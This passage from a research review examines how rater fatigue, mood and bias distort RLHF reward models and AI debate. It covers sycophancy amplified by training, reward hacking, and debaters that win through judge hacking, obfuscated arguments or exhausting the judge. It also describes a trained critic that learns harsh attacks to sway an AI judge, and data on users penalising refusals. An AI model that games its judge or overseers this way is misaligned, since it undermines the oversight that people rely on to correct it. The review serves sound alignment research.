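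Confident answers also got higher marks. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers seem more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference to the wordy, chatty style of ChatGPT's answers.

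More recent work supports the concern about confidence but also suggests that hedging can be useful. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes people's preference for certain-sounding answers as one reason training makes models overconfident. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. The caution in the study by Hosking and colleagues was not reliable in this sense, because the researchers had told the models to sound cautious whether or not the answer was right. If a model hedged only when it was likely to be wrong, its tone would help the rater find the errors.

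### Answers that agree with the rater

An answer can also please a rater by agreeing with her. Vargiu and colleagues review evidence that people look harder for flaws in claims they dislike and find welcome claims more convincing, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that training models to satisfy people's preferences can lead the models to give sycophantic answers instead of truthful ones.

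In the opinion data of Vargiu and colleagues, arguments that readers disagreed with changed their opinions more than arguments they agreed with, by 0.66 standard deviations in Switzerland and 0.43 in the United States. People may well prefer agreeable answers despite this, because the size of a shift also depends on where the reader started. Somebody who already supports a proposal at 9 out of 10 has almost no room to move further towards it, while an opponent at 1 has plenty. Extreme answers also tend to be less extreme the second time people give them, whatever they read in between.

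### Refusals

Refusals are perhaps the clearest case of people marking down a chatbot's answer for something other than its facts. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) studied 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and choose the better reply. Pasch separated refusals made for ethical reasons, such as possible harm, from those made for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, then judged the same replies.

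| Judge | Ethical refusals that won | Same, leaving out ties | Technical refusals that won | Same, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 14% | 16% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 38% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 32% | 24% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users, partly because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. Excluding ties, ethical refusals still won two to three times as often with the AI judges as with users, but AI judges and users differed little on technical refusals.

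Pasch also controlled for the length of each reply and for whether the competing reply was a refusal. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged and by 12 when GPT-4o judged. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with either judge.

A refusal gives users nothing they asked for, so they have good reason to prefer almost any real answer. That doesn't explain why they disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals may come across as moralising or patronising, which would fit reactance, since users have been told they shouldn't have asked.

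However, Pasch's figures for disclaimers suggest that moralising isn't the whole explanation. Replies that raised an ethical concern and then answered lost only about 6 points with users, compared with 9 for replies that mentioned a technical limitation before answering. If people mainly objected to the moral tone, we would expect the ethical disclaimers to do worse. Users may object to moral comments mostly when they get no answer. Or ethical and technical refusals may follow different kinds of question. For example, someone who asks for a rude joke probably knows the chatbot could have written one.

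These judges had made the refused requests themselves. A paid rater reading someone else's request has less reason to feel insulted, so the penalty may be smaller in preference data from paid raters. Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the AI judges were right.

### Hostility on the judge's side

A judge can also be hostile before reading the answer. Someone who resents AI might mark an answer down just because it is labeled as AI-written. To measure this, researchers have to show people the same text under different labels, because AI text may also be worse. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, for example, judges rated GPT-4 lower than human debaters (1.6 against 2.5 out of 5) on how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments. But GPT-4 often repeated itself, so the low score was probably deserved.

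Other people trust machines too much. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment on emergency evacuations in which people trusted a robot despite evidence that they shouldn't.

A judge's dislike of AI would do more harm in some protocols than in others. In a debate between two AI systems, or a choice between two AI answers, it counts against both sides and roughly cancels out. Consultancy has only one adviser, so a judge who dislikes AI would reject good advice along with bad.

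Judges can also become annoyed during a session. The tips for consultancy from Michael and colleagues' feedback sessions included advice to hide frustration. The judges found consultancy considerably harder than debate because they couldn't tell whether a human consultant was lying outright or leaving out important passages.

The researchers don't explain the advice, but a plausible reason is that consultants read the judge's comments, so an irritated comment would show a dishonest consultant that the judge has become suspicious. Another tip was that a dishonest consultant could then act compliant. Judges learned not to believe a consultant just because he engaged with them. A consultant's friendly manner can therefore mislead a judge, just as a hostile manner can.

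The advice for dealing with GPT-4 was less polite. Judges could tell it, "only reply with quotes or I'll vote against you", to get more evidence out of it. Judges who hid their frustration may still have felt it, and the researchers didn't measure whether frustrated judges made more mistakes. They blamed rhetoric and style for only about two of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates.

### Are calm debates easier to judge?

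The experiments above don't settle this question, which Irving and Askell left open in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Vargiu and colleagues kept the argument fixed while changing the tone, but their questions had no correct answers. Hosking and colleagues could check the answers, but their models rewrote the whole text in each tone, so the errors changed along with the wording.

A hostile debate might make judges stop paying attention. But Vargiu and colleagues also cite studies in which incivility attracted people's attention, so hostility might help judges who have already read many transcripts stay interested. Tone can also contain information. Irving and Askell list tone of voice among the signs that give human liars away, and warn that an honest debater could win because of such signs even though an AI liar might not show them. Rewriting every argument in a neutral tone would remove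 any such clues along with the insults.

One project is running experiments on a closely related question. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes a plan to give one side of a debate an advantage in presentation, then switch it to the other side and see whether the winner changes. The researchers aimed to have a first version ready by September 2026.

Suppose researchers swap which debater is hostile, and debater A wins 60% of verdicts when A is hostile and 50% when B is. Hostility then raises the win rate of whoever uses it by about five percentage points, and A would win about 55% of the time if the tone favoured neither side. But the swap can't show whether hostility makes judges stop listening, because they might do so equally in both versions. To detect that, researchers would also need a version in which both debaters stay calm, and a question whose answer they already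 know.

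## How do tired, absent or irritated raters change a reward model?

Preference data usually contain nothing to show whether a rater was alert, bored or annoyed. To turn the recorded choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ is

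$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a question leaves the probabilities unchanged.

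The formula assumes that each pair has one fixed probability. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the reward depend on the rater's state $s$ as well. The data then reflect an average over all the states that raters were in:

$$\bar P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(y \mid s) - r(y' \mid s)\big)\big].$$

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to fit the mixture of all the raters' preferences. If nearly all the raters were alert, that mixture is close to what alert raters prefer.

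### Guesses and shortcuts

Suppose attentive raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Suppose also that raters stop reading on 30% of pairs and either click at random or pick the longer answer.

| Labels | Better answer wins when it is longer | Better answer wins when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| All attentive | 80% (gap 1.39) | 80% (gap 1.39) |
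| 30% random | 71% (gap 0.90) | 71% (gap 0.90) |
| 30% for the longer answer | 86% (gap 1.82) | 56% (gap 0.24) |

Random clicking shrinks the gap but leaves the order intact, and more labels can make up for the weaker signal. The shortcut makes the reward model reward length, which the attentive raters ignored. If the model adds up a bonus for quality and a bonus for length, the last row gives about 1.03 for being better and 0.79 for being longer.

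The better answer still scores higher in every row. But a system in training can write longer answers than any the raters saw. If the length bonus grows in proportion to length, an answer with twice as much padding gets 1.57, which is more than the bonus for being better.

A rater's habit of clicking on the left-hand answer becomes random error if the developer shuffles the sides. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that consistently flipping labels to one side is equivalent to symmetric noise. Some biases in rating scales are nearly harmless. When researchers systematically shifted the training ratings in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without the shift.

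A rater's irritation also cancels out when it applies equally to both answers, but if her mood makes her especially impatient with refusals or corrections, her ratings lower the reward for those responses.

### What bad labels do to real reward models

Reward models lose surprisingly little accuracy when raters guess on many of the labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random. It fell to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were.

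However, accuracy can miss damage because it measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of a public preference dataset before training. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the two answers' rewards halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. A random click is wrong half the time, so the 30% of random labels in the table are equivalent to swapping 15%, almost enough to halve the small model's gap.

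Wu also found that random errors may bias a reward model. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which left the labels with no information about quality. The two figures are different kinds of correlation coefficient, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, a reward model with little else to learn from seems to rely on length, even if no rater favoured longer answers.

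The damage from rating errors depends on which pairs they affect. In Wu's experiment, reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Tired raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where a lapse of attention is enough to change the choice. However, guessing would still get about half of those pairs right, whereas Wu reversed every one.

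### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

If a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the chance of preferring an answer by $\delta$, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the average as

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the chance without the altered state. When the better answer is shorter, raters who pick by length never choose it, so $\delta = -0.8$ and the rate falls from 80% to $0.8 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 56\%$. This shift is a systematic error, so hiring more people under the same conditions only gives a more precise estimate of 56%, even if each rater gets tired independently of the others.

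Raters on the same shift for the same vendor may make correlated errors because they share working conditions. For $N$ raters in clusters of $n$, with a correlation of $\rho$ within each cluster, the effective number of independent raters is $N/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 would be equivalent to only about 48 independent raters if $\rho$ were 0.1. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for preference raters, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

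Developers often check quality by measuring how often raters agree. Two raters who each choose the better answer with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. In the worked example, attentive raters agree 68% of the time. If each rater clicks at random on 30% of pairs, agreement falls to 59%. If each instead picks the longer answer on 30% of pairs, agreement is 63%, assuming that the better answer is longer half the time. Raters who pick the longer answer therefore score higher on this check than raters who click at random, although their habit is more harmful.

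The agreement check fails completely if all the raters take the shortcut on the same pairs, perhaps in the last hour of a shared shift. They then agree on all of those pairs, which raises overall agreement to 78%, ten points higher than among attentive raters.

Testing the reward model on labels held back from training has the same weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same raters labelled the training and test sets, their bias is in both and the test can't reveal it.

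Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much, because a plausible explanation is weak evidence that someone chose with care. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between AI answers and then justify each choice. On some trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and their reasons for the swapped answers were as long as their genuine ones and took as much time to write.

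An average over the whole project can also hide a change in agreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Overall it was 0.76, which is conventionally considered "excellent". Two of the three students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, a possible sign that they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

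The three students' agreement was 0.98 on tweets they all labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. This could mean people working at the same time are in a similar state. But the students did the early batches closer together and the later ones around tests and deadlines, so timing and workload changed together. Nobody checked the labels against independent correct answers, so the 0.98 measures only how much the students agreed.

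### How training enlarges a bias

Training a system against a reward model makes high-scoring answers more common. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in the ideal case the trained system gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose half of a model's answers to some question are long, half are short, and all are equally good. With the length bonus of 0.79 from the worked example, training raises the share of long answers to 83% if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and to 98% if it is 0.2. The raters took the shortcut on only 30% of pairs, but the trained system now takes it almost every time.

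In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this process for answers that endorse a user's false belief. They proved that training makes such answers more common exactly when endorsing the belief is positively correlated with the exponential of the reward across the starting model's answers. Training can't amplify a behaviour that the starting model never shows, and it has little effect on one that the model almost always shows.

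They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy became more common on those questions as the number of replies grew, and less common on the rest. Optimisation therefore favoured whichever kind of reply the reward model already scored higher, which on most questions was the correction. The experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from raters, or what state they were in.

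In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced some biases in reward models to the training labels. When only one of two answers used technical jargon, the original raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When the researchers added jargon to answers and asked new raters to compare the versions, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. The original raters had chosen answers laid out as lists 65.5% of the time, and the models later preferred them 89.5% of the time. The new raters also mostly preferred the lists, which makes that increase less worrying.

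If training continues long enough, it can make the answers worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human raters. As the system moved away from its starting point, its score from the gold model rose and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed the problem, but by less each time. New feedback from raters who used the same shortcut would also bring the bias back.

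The fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Its ranking is still perfect, so choosing the top-scoring answer can never do systematic harm. Errors do such harm when they favour something that training can produce more of.

A bias that developers discover may also be hard to remove. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. The researchers also proved that developers cannot tell from any score on a fixed set of test answers whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it to another feature. Developers therefore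 have to examine the answers the system writes after training.

OpenAI has described a similar case in a product, though it involved users rather than paid raters. In April 2025, the company updated ChatGPT using an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* interprets this as training the system to please customers immediately instead of helping them. Neither account discusses the users' attention or mood.

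### Distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on distress, which could bias many raters in the same way if they work under the same strain. They suggest that distressed raters prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and wait before suggesting help. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity". The idea comes partly from attachment theory, which holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety.

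Distress could affect preference data in two ways. People who label violent or abusive material might later compare chatbot answers while still upset, or the comparisons themselves might involve abuse or self-harm. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it doesn't show how often the same people also rank answers.

Training could amplify even a modest effect of distress on raters' choices. If a fifth of labels came from distressed raters, and distress raised their chance of choosing a validating answer by 15 points, the overall rate of choosing that answer would rise from 50% to 53%. The reward gap would be 0.12, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the odds of the validating answer would more than triple. These numbers are illustrative.

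The paper makes five predictions:

1. The more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Affected models show the style most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral factual questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. When users are in distress, affected models do much more validating than redirecting towards help or solutions.
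5. On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards emotional support instead of standard refusals.

Only the first prediction would be tested by measuring raters directly, and that requires data that AI companies keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run, with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety. Researchers would collect at least five answers per prompt from each model and measure things like how early validation appears, how often the model hedges and how much therapeutic language it uses.

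A planned pilot would test whether these measures work by applying them to three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. It would count as a success if the difference between emotional and neutral prompts varied by at least 0.3 standard deviations between versions. The pilot can't show what effect human distress has, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used to train the second version.

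Even a clear result from the full audit could have other explanations. A company might deliberately train its chatbot to comfort grieving users and answer factual questions plainly, which would produce the pattern in the second prediction without any distressed raters. The direction of the effect is also a guess, since a rater numbed by hours of disturbing text might prefer brisk answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the whole account as a hypothesis. They offer no evidence that distress changed anyone's preference labels or that any deployed model was affected.

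### Do preference labels change during a session?

To test such ideas, researchers need preference labels linked to the time of day, how far into a session the rater was, or the rater's workload. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets often have timestamps but usually lack records of breaks, workload and what raters saw earlier.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters chose between two answers, and by 0.03 an hour when they used sliders to show support, opposition and uncertainty. These numbers are very weak evidence, because each group had only five raters and the paper never defines "quality".

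In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers checked for fatigue by recording, in order, how long people spent on each of 60 pairs of stories. The fastest rater kept a steady pace. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rater's judgement was steady too. Among the students labelling tweets, agreement held between the first and second batches, when they sped up most, and fell sharply only after their speed had levelled off.

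Repeated comparisons are more informative. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 preference judgements three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The attentive raters in the worked example would agree with themselves at the same rate if they made each choice independently. So raters can be this inconsistent without being tired, and the researchers didn't test whether the inconsistency depended on the time or the rater's workload.

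A study of a related kind of judgement found a change between days but little change within a batch. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked phrases in research papers as annoying or not. Within each batch, one person's rate of "annoying" labels was flat, and the other's was flat after the first fifth of the items. But one of them labelled 5.6% of recent items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another done on a different day. The items came in random order, so a run of worse writing probably doesn't explain the difference. A change of mood or standards could, but two people are too few to tell us much about raters in general.

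Crowdsourced fact-checking is closer to judging AI answers, and the signs there are worse. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis, reports that workers spent much longer on the first statements they judged than on the last. Average time per statement also fell from 222 seconds in the first batch to 140 in the fourth, while quality declined. The thesis presents the drop in time as a possible cause of the decline in quality, not a proven one.

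Averages can hide an individual rater's abrupt withdrawal. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a worker whose labels were almost perfect for about 120 images, then became much less accurate over the rest of a 200-image session. The researchers picked this worker out of 2,571 because of that pattern, so the case doesn't show how common such collapses are.

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025), the largest study to track how long people had been working, covers simple questions about images. It analysed more than a million answers from workers on a professional platform, who took about a second for each. Disagreement with the majority first fell and then rose as people worked without a long break. The coefficients imply that disagreement was lowest after about 1.6 hours and returned to its starting level after about 3.2. In a smaller dataset with 18 workers,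 the pattern was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between workers and between images. As in the study by Hata and colleagues, workers could stop when they felt tired, and a shortcut that most of them shared would not count as an error.

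## Does debate training reward exhausting or provoking the judge?

In debate training, two AI systems earn rewards by persuading the judge, so training makes whatever led to a win more common. If judges lose track of the argument in long exchanges, or side with whoever sounds most indignant, the debaters will gradually make longer or more indignant arguments, even if neither intends to wear the judge down.

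### How training magnifies a small weakness

Suppose 2% of a debater's arguments are very long. Judges lose track of these, so a long argument wins 60% of the time and a short one 50%, regardless of merit. This would hardly matter if the debater never changed. But if developers train it with the penalty formula from the previous section, using one point per win and a $\lambda$ of 0.02, the share of long arguments rises to 75%. The opponent learns to do the same, so the advantage eventually disappears, but the judge still has to read the long arguments.

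Raters' random errors mostly average out, but in a debate, one side can gain by causing them. A debater defending the wrong answer might lose 80% of the time with an attentive judge but only half the time with one who is guessing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the possibility that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose, as people do in games like Go. The honest debater would rather keep the debate clear, but if either side can confuse the judge alone, true and false answers each win half the time, and training no longer favours the truth.

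Debaters can exploit a judge's tiredness only if they can influence it. They can lengthen the current debate, but they can't change how many debates she has already read that day, so tiredness from those earlier debates is just noise to them.

Some evidence suggests that human judges have weaknesses of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to one of four biases, such as the tendency to mistake length for quality. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but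 none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

Tiredness probably had little effect on this result, because each person judged only one debate after a practice round. The software also made it hard to skim by making judges wait before marking each turn as read. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swung at least one of six AI judges and swung none the other way. This selection is a very mild version of training, which tries many arguments and keeps the ones that work.

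### Judge hacking in debate

Judge hacking, or winning through the judge's errors, is most dangerous in recursive debate. In this format, the debaters split a question into smaller ones, pick one, and repeat the process until they reach a question the judge can decide directly. The verdict on the whole question may then depend on one small question that the debaters chose.

According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) said that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots".

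A judge's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how safe it is to train debaters against her. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their finding that debate made human judges more accurate. Their debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trained to win debates, so the result applies to ordinary arguments, not the worst ones a trained debater could find.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

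An OpenAI team took up the call for human debate experiments in the second half of 2019, according to *Writeup* by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues. By 2020, dishonest human debaters had caused trouble in several ways, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. Some avoided precise answers and steered the debate away from the weak parts of their case. Others made an ambiguous statement early on and later claimed whichever meaning suited them.

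The team changed the rules in response. Debaters had to list their claims and objections separately, and each round covered only one of them. To deal with ambiguity, the team proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the later debate and so can't reinterpret the statement to fit it.

One problem Barnes and Christiano describe comes close to exhausting the judge. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could decide. Their solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next.

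They found no solution for what they call obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has many steps, only a few of which are false. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, so the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. The honest debater uses a reliable test to show that the number is composite. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. They had more trouble with physics questions, including ones about icebergs and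 a ball on a string, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones.

A judge who checks only a few steps learns almost nothing when they all pass. If one step in 200 is false and she checks ten at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. The dishonest argument would therefore pass 95% of the time, almost as often as an honest one, which would always pass.

Michael and colleagues saw no significant problem of this kind in their debates about science-fiction stories. When they reviewed 24 debates that ended in wrong verdicts, only about one was hard to follow even for an attentive judge. This doesn't really conflict with the earlier result, because both debaters had read the story and could often quote the line that settled a claim, which made false steps hard to hide. A physicist's confidence in an answer may come from long experience, which is much harder to quote. For questions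 of that sort, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has since proposed a protocol intended to prevent dishonest debaters from winning through obfuscation.

### Too complex, or only too long

An obfuscated argument would defeat even a rested and engaged judge, because the honest debater can't tell her where the flaw is. A long argument can instead win by tiring the judge. The honest debater finds the flaw and points it out, perhaps in round eight, but by then the judge is no longer reading carefully. A break would help her with the long argument but not with the obfuscated one.

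Researchers could test whether an argument's length alone lowered judges' accuracy by giving the same transcripts to rested judges with plenty of time and checking whether accuracy recovers.

The limited evidence suggests that judges of ordinary debates err more often because they are inattentive than because the debate is too complex. Khan and colleagues reviewed their human judges' 161 wrong verdicts. In debates, they blamed the judge's inattention nearly three times as often as they blamed a debate that would have confused even an attentive judge. Michael and colleagues' review of their human debates suggests the same conclusion. Neither review shows that the inattentive judges were tired. Debaters trained for longer against a judge might produce more confusing debates.

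Tiredness can also make a complex argument harder to judge. Barnes and Christiano laid out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. If a verdict depended on judging 30 steps correctly, a judge who was right 99% of the time on each step would get all 30 right 74% of the time. At 97%, she would do so only 40% of the time. A drop in accuracy too small for most of the fatigue studies to detect could therefore make a judge much less likely to follow an honest argument to the end.

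### When the average hides a bad round

The UK AISI post on dodging systematic human errors, which Irving wrote in 2025, tries to protect debate without knowing where people go wrong. It assumes only that they don't go wrong too often. If $H(x)$ is a person's answer to question $x$, and $\mu$ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

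where $\varepsilon$ is a small fraction such as 5%.

In Irving's protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Bob may replace the human's answers with anything he likes on up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. If both debaters are good enough, Alice can win only with an argument that survives whichever answers Bob replaces. This defeats false statements that depend on a single human mistake, but also true statements that depend on a single fragile answer.

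Bob would need a rule for which questions he rejects, but there are far too many questions for him to write it all out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question separately, with no memory of the others. Developers can then draw questions from $\mu$ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.

Now consider an invented judge who tires during a ten-round debate. She answers 1.1% of questions wrongly in each of rounds one to nine and 40% in round ten. Her average is

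$$\frac{9 \times 1.1\% + 40\%}{10} \approx 5\%,$$

so she satisfies the assumption with $\varepsilon$ at 5%. But a debater who can delay the deciding point until round ten faces a judge who is wrong 40% of the time, which is 36 times her error rate in the earlier rounds. An experimenter who reported only the average would never know.

Irving's post warns that trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions, but in the invented case the questions needn't change. In Irving's notation, a person's answer depends only on the question and chance, so an easy question in round ten is treated the same as in round one. To include tiredness, $x$ would have to cover the round as well as the question, and $\mu$ would have to reflect when trained debaters raise their deciding points. Developers can observe that timing by reading the debates.

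With that change, Bob's rejections would give some protection. If a tenth of all questions come up in round ten, a 5% allowance lets him replace the answers to half of them. He can choose which half, so Alice gains nothing by saving a false claim for the end. But if Bob can also delay the debate, he can push an honest Alice's deciding point into round ten and reject the answer.

One reader of the post asked how anybody could measure $\varepsilon$ on questions with no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger expert teams who have more time, or to raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly. Readers also objected that the answers relevant to one debate may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Bob could then replace all the relevant answers without exceeding his allowance, and Alice would lose even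 if she was right.

### What debaters learned in 2026

Researchers have recently begun training capable AI debaters, but with AI judges. Human judges would be far too slow. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, needed 512 debates for each training step and about 100 steps for each run. At 15 minutes a debate, a human judge would need about 12,800 hours per run. Developers could instead adjust an AI judge to agree with a small set of human verdicts, as Wells and colleagues envisage. An AI judge doesn't tire, but it could learn to judge long debates badly if the people it imitates did.

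In one experiment, a system solved competition maths problems, a second system criticised each solution, and a weaker model acted as judge, accepting or rejecting the solution. The solver became more accurate during training. But in the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake, and the judge came to accept these attacks. A stronger judge did so more slowly.

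So training did produce hostility, at least towards the other debater, because hostility won debates. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. The solver could still improve because the judge was more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, even when rejecting most of both. Wells and colleagues describe the improvement only as "signs-of-life" because they ran each version once and had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison method.

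Human judges might respond differently. In the political experiments described earlier, rudeness made arguments seem less logical but barely changed how persuasive they were. A person who reads the same furious attack in 50 debates may also start to discount it, whereas the AI judge began each debate with no memory of earlier ones. But a person might also get tired of reading attacks.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, got a better result with Google's Gemini models. They compared debate with ordinary training, in which the same kind of judge saw the solution but no criticism. Under ordinary training, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. When the researchers rewarded the solver using the correct answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

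Gentler training may explain some of the durability. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But that alone wouldn't explain the higher peak, and both debaters seem to have largely stopped improving well before training ended.

Under ordinary training, the judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the solver got better at winning its approval. The researchers had frozen the judge, so the change must have come from the solutions. This is the closest these experiments come to training a system to make its judge withdraw, although a shorter assessment doesn't necessarily mean a judge is bored. With a critic present, the judge continued to work through the solutions carefully.

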